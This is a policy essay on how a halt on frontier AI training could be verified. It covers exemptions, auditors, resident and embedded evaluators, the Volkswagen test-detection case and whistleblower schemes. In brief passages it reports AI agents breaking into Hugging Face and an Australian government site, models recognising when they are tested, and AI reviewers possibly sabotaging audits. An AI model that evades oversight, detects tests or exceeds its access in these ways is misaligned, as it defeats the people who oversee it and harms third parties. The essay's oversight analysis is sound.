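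JARPA II failed the test for several reasons. Japan had given little consideration to non-lethal methods and had not properly explained how it chose its sample sizes. It killed about 3,600 minke whales over eight seasons, roughly half its target, and only 103 in the last season, yet it did not revise its objectives. It killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. The programme had no end date, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine whales.

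The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan stayed out of Antarctic whaling for one season, then returned in late 2015 with a redesigned programme to kill 333 minke whales a year. By then it had withdrawn disputes about living marine resources from the court's jurisdiction. In 2019 it left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### What carries over to AI

An authority could use the court's test without deciding what a company really wanted. If a company asked for a 10^25 FLOP run to test a safety method, the authority could ask whether it could test the method on an existing model, why the run had to be that large, when the project would end, and what earlier exempt runs had produced. A company that wanted the model more than the research would struggle to answer these questions well.

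An AI authority would have to apply the test earlier than the court did, before a training run and again while it was under way. Japan had been whaling under permits for 26 years when the court ruled, but a company with 325 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The court could still protect the remaining whales, but if an AI authority rejected an exemption only after the run, the model would already exist and the company could copy it.

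The precedent is less informative about a company acting against its government's wishes, because Japan's government supported the whaling and issued the permits itself, so nobody had to deceive it. A company could not approve its own run above 10^22 FLOP under the MIRI draft, nor leave the agreement as Japan left the commission. The precedent more closely resembles a halt in which each state grants exemptions to its own companies. A government that wanted its favored company to stay ahead could then approve one large "safety" project after another, and other states would have to challenge those approvals.

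### Registration, size limits and outside approval

Scher suggests that organisations likely to do restricted research should register their plans for controlled research in advance. He thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, since a company could leave a forbidden experiment off its plan. But a company that did so would have trouble claiming it had misunderstood the rules. A registered plan would also give inspectors something to compare with the chips and code a project uses. The main difficulty is that even honest researchers cannot always predict what a project will lead to.

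Whaling shows that registration needs to come with a power to refuse. The Montreal Protocol handled its exemptions better. After rich countries phased out CFCs, which deplete the ozone layer, each country that wanted an exemption for uses such as asthma inhalers needed the other members to approve the quantities, with advice from a technical panel. The MIRI draft likewise takes the decision away from the company's own government. But the United States or China could refuse permission in order to hold back the other's industry.

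Reviewing plans looks manageable. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000. If one attendee in ten registered a plan each year and each plan took half a day to review, the authority would need about 16 full-time reviewers. Large or disputed projects would take far longer. Scher and colleagues suggest automating much of the routine screening.

Size limits on exempt work also have a precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows laboratories to make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare it. Above that amount, it needs approval and may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. Because the limits apply to the year's total, a laboratory cannot avoid them by dividing a large amount into small batches.

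A halt could set annual limits for each company and each model. The New York and California laws already count later modifications toward a model's total training compute. Barnett mentions a possible budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, or 1.2 × 10^22 a year, which is about 6% of what 16 H100s can do in that time. But the first four innovations in the table would each have fitted into one month's budget, so such limits would do more to stop companies from using new methods than from discovering them.

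A duty to publish results would expose projects that produced no science, as it did in the whaling case. Compliance with such duties is mixed, however. American law requires many clinical trials to report their results within a year, but a 2020 study in *The Lancet* by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41% had done so. Publishing AI research could also spread dangerous training methods. Scher therefore proposes that authorities review controlled research before publication. A confidential report to the body that grants exemptions would let it judge the results without spreading them.

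### The cost to legitimate research

Most small academic projects, and even some medical models, would fall below the limit at which permission is required. Researchers whose projects exceed it would have to disclose their data and code and wait for the inspectors' approval. A hospital might be unable to send patient records to foreign officials, though the draft would let inspectors review data on site and forbid them to take copies.

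The research ban would affect more people than the limits on training. Prohibited research includes improvements that would greatly reduce the computing needed for general-purpose AI, and a university group could think of one without access to a large cluster. The draft would also bar researchers from teaching or publishing prohibited methods. Scher notes that computer scientists often work in public code repositories, a practice that would have to change for high-risk work. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers.

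Unclear exemptions can discourage lawful research even when nobody is prosecuted. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU act applies to researchers much more often than they realise, partly because ordinary ways of publishing research can make it apply. Under a halt, a researcher who misjudged the limits of an exemption might face prison. Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the Research Controls division what is allowed and report accidental discoveries through a secure channel. Some researchers would probably still avoid the whole area.

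Restrictions can also outlast their usefulness. The United States treated strong encryption as a military item until 1996, which held back its private development and use. Scher warns that governments could use research controls to suppress legitimate work or persecute political opponents, and that even well-meaning officials could apply them badly.

Some AI researchers would lose their jobs however carefully governments drew the exemptions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. A similar fund could pay AI researchers to do safety and medical work, which would leave companies with fewer unemployed specialists to recruit for a secret project.

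## Auditors and resident inspectors

A company that claims to have stopped training, or to be doing only exempt research, will have to convince auditors who have access to its operations. Sensors can help show what a known chip is doing. Auditors can also read the company's records, question its staff and test its models. A company hiding a training run would have to keep all of that evidence consistent.

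### What an auditor would examine

An auditor would probably start with the log of jobs run on the company's chips. The hours logged for those jobs should add up to the hours the chips were in use, and the log should match records that other firms hold, such as electricity bills. At about one kilowatt per H100, including cooling, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 700 megawatt-hours, which costs $56,000 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is too little to notice on the bill of a data centre with 100,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 8% of the centre's electricity for the year, but even that would look normal if the company had logged it as inference.

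Bills are more useful for a site that is supposed to be closed. A cluster of 325 H100s draws about as much power as 270 American homes, so a company would have to explain that load in a supposedly empty building. Cloud invoices would show whether the company had rented chips elsewhere. The auditor should get these records directly from the utility and the cloud provider. The accounting firm EY approved the German payments company Wirecard's accounts for years, based partly on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. In 2020 it emerged that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist.

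The halt should also be visible in the company's code, because engineers who only serve finished models have little reason to write new training methods or prepare new training data. Scher suggests that companies could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code, which would make its history hard to rewrite before an audit.

An auditor might learn more from staff assignments than from the power bill. A company that stops pre-training has to find other work for the people who did it, and an auditor can ask what they now do and check their answers against meeting notes and code changes. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But a small training run might occupy only a few engineers, and they could also have genuine work to show the auditor.

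Finally, auditors could test the company's models at the start of the halt and again at intervals, though the company could hide some models from them. If a model had improved, someone must have found better algorithms, better data or more computing, or made a lawful change such as giving it better tools. Scher would treat an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot reliably predict how a model's abilities depend on what went into it, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

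METR, the nonprofit where Kinniment works, showed what an investigation inside a company can establish when it spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October 2026.

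During a halt, an auditor would ask much the same questions about how far the models had improved and why. But Anthropic had invited METR in and supplied the data. Also, 325 H100s could finish a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling in 90 days, so an eleven-week investigation that began with the run would end only about two weeks before the run finished.

### Audits, inspectors, code review and signatures

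Scher's catalogue includes several ways to check a company that has declared itself to the authorities.

| Check | How it works | Precedent Scher cites |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audit of records | The company keeps records of code, meetings and computing, and hands over a selection on request | Declarations and access to records under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Resident inspectors | Full-time auditors from the verification authority work inside the company | Inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 |
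| Automated code review | An AI system screens all the code and flags possible violations | Software that scans code for bugs and security flaws |
| Signed statements | Several employees from different divisions state that no banned research is active or planned | Executives' certification of accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |

Periodic audits are easier for a company to accept, but Scher thinks they provide weaker evidence than resident inspectors do. A company that knew the date of its annual audit could fit four 90-day runs between audits. The auditor would then have to rely on traces in the records, whereas a resident inspector might notice the runs as they happened.

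Resident inspectors can still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were on site. The operator later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information, and it agreed to pay $28 million. Residents may also grow too friendly with the people they inspect, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long they stay at one plant.

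Automated review can cover far more code than a human inspector could read. It could also protect trade secrets by reporting only that a piece of code contained a banned method, without showing anyone the code. But inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the reviewing system. Scher also considers that the AI might sabotage the review.

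Signed statements are the cheapest check. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their company's financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Convictions are not guaranteed. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

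Scher thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent adversary. His version requires at least five signatures from different parts of the company, which makes a lie harder to arrange. If five people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 30% chance of refusing to sign, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would refuse (1 − 0.7^5). But people who did not know about the run would sign in good faith, so the signatories should include whoever controls the chips, the money and the security systems.

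### Whole-Lab Inspection

In August 2026 Choussat and Khoja combined several of these checks in a proposal called Whole-Lab Inspection, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at each other's leading AI companies and question employees. They would also have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. Choussat and Khoja compare this access to what a company's head of information security can see.

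They argue that a slowdown is already verifiable because AI companies have built most of the monitoring themselves. They say most of these companies record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation, and keep logs of experiments to manage their chips. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records and then examine the jobs that used the most computing. To enforce limits on post-training, inspectors could measure a model before and after, and look at which skills the training data was meant to teach.

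One objection to foreign inspectors is that they would learn the companies' trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can already steal most of these secrets, because researchers change jobs and publish their work, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's military bases for more than two decades.

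This reply may persuade a government that assumes its rival has already stolen the secrets, but it does little to reassure a company, because an inspector would have access to everything, while a theft is uncertain and may be incomplete. But a government checking its own companies could use its own inspectors and make it a crime for them to disclose what they learned, as it does with bank examiners.

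The companies' control over the monitoring is a bigger weakness. Inspectors reading a company's logs would not see a job that its engineers had left out. Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find hidden projects. Those sources could expose a large data centre, but a project with only 80 H100s can exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in a year. Their claim that a slowdown can be verified now is therefore convincing for frontier-scale training, but much less so for limits as low as MIRI's.

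### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests for years because the company controlled the software that the tests relied on. A laboratory measures exhaust by running a car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. American carmakers do most of this testing themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency repeats some of it. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's software detected the test from clues such as speed, running time and steering wheel position. It ran the emissions controls at full strength during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

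The people who found the discrepancy had no authority over Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to test how diesel cars built to strict American standards performed in ordinary driving. In 2013 the engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

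A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the team tested them on rollers in a California government laboratory, so faulty engines could not easily explain the difference.

The university's results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and in December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. They and the federal agency then withheld approval of the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen could explain the results. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, 16 months after the university's results came out.

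About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The chief executive resigned within days of the scandal becoming public. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, part of a total cost of more than €30 billion. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years, and a German court convicted four former managers and engineers in 2025. The American plea agreement also put an independent monitor inside the company for three years.

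Volkswagen knew when and how the laboratory would test its cars, but it could not prepare for the road test because the engineers owned the instruments and chose the route. The equivalent for AI companies would be meters owned by the inspectors, records obtained directly from suppliers, and unannounced visits. The engineers needed only a Volkswagen to drive, but inspectors would need a legal right to enter an AI company's data centres.

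### Audit laws and the White House accord

No AI audit law yet requires auditors to check whether a company has stopped training. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and legislators removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it in 2025. These audits examine whether a developer follows its safety rules. A halt could use the same auditors, but they would need further powers to look for hidden chips.

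California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report auditors' misconduct. Without a system like this, any firm can call itself an AI auditor, and a company could look for the most lenient one.

The only federal arrangement is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a company team that tests the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that reviews the reports. The accord does not specify what the auditor must test or who may do the work, and no federal agency supervises compliance.

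CNA reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about 1 February if counted from its announcement on 4 October.

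### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In September Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, partly so that any promise to slow down could be verified. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

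Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. This improves on earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

METR's November findings show both the value and the limits of access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator who depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill might have kept quiet about the threshold.

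However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He also said this assessment was separate from the new programme of embedded evaluators. In a halt, METR could give the full evidence to a regulator, but the public would still have to take METR's conclusions on trust.

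OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to see whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December.

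The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not employee-like. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. In a halt, a company would almost certainly use a forbidden model only internally.

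The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

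Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the September pledge. Both views seem fair. These evaluators are there to study how models behave. Their presence might discourage a company from starting a forbidden run, but they could not rule out such a run without access to all the company's computing, money and staff.

They can still see more than outsiders who test only a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI firm, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

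### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An evaluator whom the company can dismiss has much less power than a nuclear inspector. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also questions its independence, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them.

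The companies also influence what the public learns. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish, although Anthropic softened its position within days. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports.

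Funding is a similar problem. Transluce is taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but an industry of auditors would need to be paid. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for the work.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In a 2013 study of 473 factories there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. As an experiment, the researchers randomly chose some of the factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to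 pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

A halt could use the same arrangement. AI companies would pay a levy into a fund, and the regulator would choose the auditors and re-check some of their work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but those companies cannot choose their inspectors. Because there are only a few leading AI companies, the regulator would have to rotate auditors often to keep them from depending on one client.

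### What the company does not know or declare

Even an honest company may give its auditor a false account if it has lost track of its own systems. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

In another case, OpenAI was late to report that its systems had gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack. It also reports a lawsuit in which California alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI, a claim no court has yet tested.

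An executive who had not yet learned of such an incident could sign a false statement without lying. If AI agents could start training jobs, the executive might also not know about a forbidden run. A deadline that began only when the company discovered a violation would also reward the company for not looking. Legislators could require companies to monitor their systems and send copies of the logs to the inspectorate as the work happened, so that auditors would not have to wait for the company to notice a violation.

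That would still leave sites the company had never declared. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying a research ban, and a resident inspector in San Francisco could not see a rented room in another city. The audit might pick up payments to an unfamiliar supplier, a large transfer of model weights or a team that was often away. But 33 H100s cost about $1 million, and within 90 days they could break the MIRI draft's limit on improving an existing model. If a friendly investor paid for them and the engineers worked in their spare time, an auditor might find nothing in the company's books and logs.

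## Whistleblowers

Even a training run kept out of a company's books needs people to carry it out, and any of them could report it. Sensors and resident inspectors only work at sites the authorities already know about, but an insider can tell them about a new one. Scher ranks whistleblowers among the best means of finding covert projects and thinks a reporting scheme would be easy to set up and hard to abuse.

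A tip can also give investigators grounds for a search. Scher suggests that search warrants come from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A small cluster's electricity bill alone would hardly persuade such a judge, but someone who had worked at the site could describe the chips, the model and the people who paid for them.

### What a reporting scheme needs

The MIRI draft offers incentives and a safe harbour to researchers who report secret operations. A national scheme would have to fill in the details, starting with where people should report. A company hotline is no use if the executives who oversee it ordered the secret training. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) recounts that Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's forensic laboratory, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound methods between 1992 and 1997, and they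 ignored him.

A halt would need a channel for whistleblowers to reach the national regulator, and a second one to the international inspectorate in case the government was protecting the company. Both should accept anonymous reports and let officials ask follow-up questions, because a first report may be too vague to act on. Clear orders from leaders to report violations also help. Scher cites the CIA director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Their replies filled nearly 700 pages.

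Employees who report violations may lose their jobs, their shares and their prospects in a small industry. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing staff to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after an outcry. A law can void such contracts and force employers to reinstate or compensate people they dismiss for reporting.

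It should also stop companies from suing over trade secrets. Since 2016 US law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected violation. International inspectors are not on that list, so a company might be able to sue an American engineer who went straight to them.

The reward has to be comparable to what the whistleblower stands to lose. If an engineer owns $5 million worth of shares and the report destroys the company, a 10% award covers the loss only if the authorities collect at least $50 million in fines. A shell company might have no money to collect, so the government would have to guarantee a minimum payment.

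The people who know most about a secret project will often have broken the law themselves, and a whistleblower scheme has to attract them too. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Applications for immunity rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A similar rule for AI would give everyone in a secret project a reason to confess before a colleague did.

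Whistleblowers are harder to protect across borders. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower living abroad. But the same year, a US appeals court ruled that the law against retaliation did not protect a Taiwanese man who had reported suspected bribery at Siemens in China. Foreigners in the United States on a skilled-worker visa who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another employer or leave. Scher suggests asylum guarantees that extend to a whistleblower's family.

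### The chance that somebody reports

If N people know about a secret run and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 200 people and a 1% chance each, that is about 87%. The table shows how quickly this chance falls as the group shrinks.

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
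| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |

Suppose that only 20 of a project's 200 employees know that the run is illegal, and the other 180 see only fragments, such as a batch of data to clean or a server to repair. If each of the 20 has a 1% chance of reporting something useful and each of the 180 has a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one useful report is about 32%. Companies already divide work this way to protect trade secrets, so the division need not arouse suspicion.

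People in the same company also influence each other. Suppose the staff are equally likely to be loyal, in which case nobody reports, or unhappy, in which case each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 87% to 49%. A company would also try to pick loyal people for a secret project, which would lower the average. Staff might also keep quiet because they expect somebody else to speak.

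Someone also has to act on the report. If each of the 200 people has a 1% chance of reporting and each report independently has a 50% chance of leading to an inspection, the chance of at least one inspection is 63%.

### Grimes's much lower estimate

All these figures depend on the assumed 1%, which is a round number and not a measurement. Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, estimated the rate from real cases and got a far lower figure. He wanted to show that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could not stay secret for long. His formula for the chance of exposure within t years is:

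L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each person's chance of leaking in a year. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. Rearranging the formula gives p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 ÷ t)^(1/N). The last column applies his rates to 200 people.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Chance of exposure within a year if 200 know |
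|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.08% |
| Unsound FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% | 4.7% |

At the lowest rate, a project of 200 people would have less than a 1% chance of being exposed over ten years. If that rate applied to a halt, whistleblowers would be almost useless against a project of that size.

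But Grimes chose high headcounts to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For PRISM he counted the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the rate would be a hundred times higher. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 analysts were directly involved in the hair analysis behind the scandal. Counting only those 28 raises the rate to 0.44% a year, and at that rate a group of 200 people would have a 44% chance of exposure within a year.

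His formula is flawed for large groups. Because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, L cannot exceed 63% in the first year, even if a million people know. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed a different error, in how the model handles groups whose size changes. In the corrected version, the chance of exposure keeps rising even as conspirators leave or die. A company that wanted to profit from a secret model for years would therefore face a growing risk of exposure.

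The choice of cases biases his estimate the other way. All three secrets came out, and the calculation cannot include secrets that nobody has exposed. So his lowest figure, which he calls an extreme lower bound, could still be too high. Tuskegee is also an odd example of a secret, since the doctors published results in medical journals.

The three cases involved government agencies, and the insiders could expect no reward. Edward Snowden faced criminal charges for exposing PRISM. Under a halt, the law would protect whistleblowers, who might receive millions. This makes the 1% figure more plausible than it would have been at the NSA, but nobody has tested it.

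### Who exposes corporate fraud

Corporate fraud is a closer comparison. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one. Employees accounted for 17%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

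Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care companies get a lot of money from the US government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The researchers found no sign that these rewards encouraged frivolous suits. The industries differ in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

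In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed significantly as a result of speaking up.

The 2010 study could cover only exposed frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three researchers estimated how many stay hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. If these companies had been no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud found among them would normally have stayed hidden. The comparison suggests that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The researchers estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

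One third is close to the 30% chance of detection in the earlier deterrence table, and at 30% the necessary penalties were well above existing caps on fines. Outsiders would find a secret model harder to study than a company's accounts, but authorities would also put much more effort into finding illegal training than they normally put into finding fraud.

Congress created the SEC's reward programme in 2010, two years after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed. The programme pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid about $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of roughly $5 million each. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, credits the programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. Some of those cases would presumably have come to light without it.

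Madoff's case also shows that tips are wasted on an agency that cannot judge them. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos had repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff since 2000. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from just two people, and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. A halt authority would need staff who could recognise a genuine report about a training run among thousands of useless ones.

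### Legal protection for AI workers

No current law or bill was written to protect people who report a breach of a halt. The table shows how far the main ones would protect them, as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Reward | Would it cover a breach of a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | Only if the breach also posed a catastrophic risk or violated SB 53 |
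| EU AI Act | Reporting channel open since November 2025; legal protection from August 2026 | None | Only if the breach also violated the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Pending in Congress | None | Probably, if the halt were federal law |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act (US) | Passed by the Senate only | 10–30% of fines collected | Only if the breach also violated export controls |

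SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trained a forbidden model might not qualify. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An older California law is more useful because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency. It would protect an engineer in San Francisco as soon as Congress put the halt into law, but might not if the halt existed only as a treaty.

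Congress might override part of SB 53. The proposed FRONTIER Act would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules, according to the office of one of the bill's authors, cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A revised version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

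In the EU, anyone can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the European AI Office through an encrypted channel. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors, shareholders and job applicants as well as employees, and it makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But the AI Act exempts work before release, so a secret training run might break few of its rules. The EU would have to extend the directive to whatever law enacted the halt.

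The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act comes closest to what a halt would need. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law on AI development, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It was still pending on 5 November and will lapse if it has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

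The SEC's existing whistleblower awards could apply indirectly. A company that told investors it had stopped training but carried on might be committing securities fraud, and a whistleblower could claim an award for reporting it. This would work best against large companies with many shareholders, and would do little against a shell company whose only investor knew about the training.

### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

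The Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act on 20 May 2026, a month after a House committee approved a companion bill, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket. The House does not appear to have passed it. In November lawmakers were trying to attach several chip bills to the annual defence bill, but neither Lau and colleagues nor The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists this one among them.

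Its sponsors want to expose violations that now go unnoticed. TSMC made chips that ended up in Huawei processors, and outsiders learned of it only when TechInsights, a research firm, examined one. By then millions of chips had reached China, according to Lawfare. Investigators of a secret training run would have no such product to examine.

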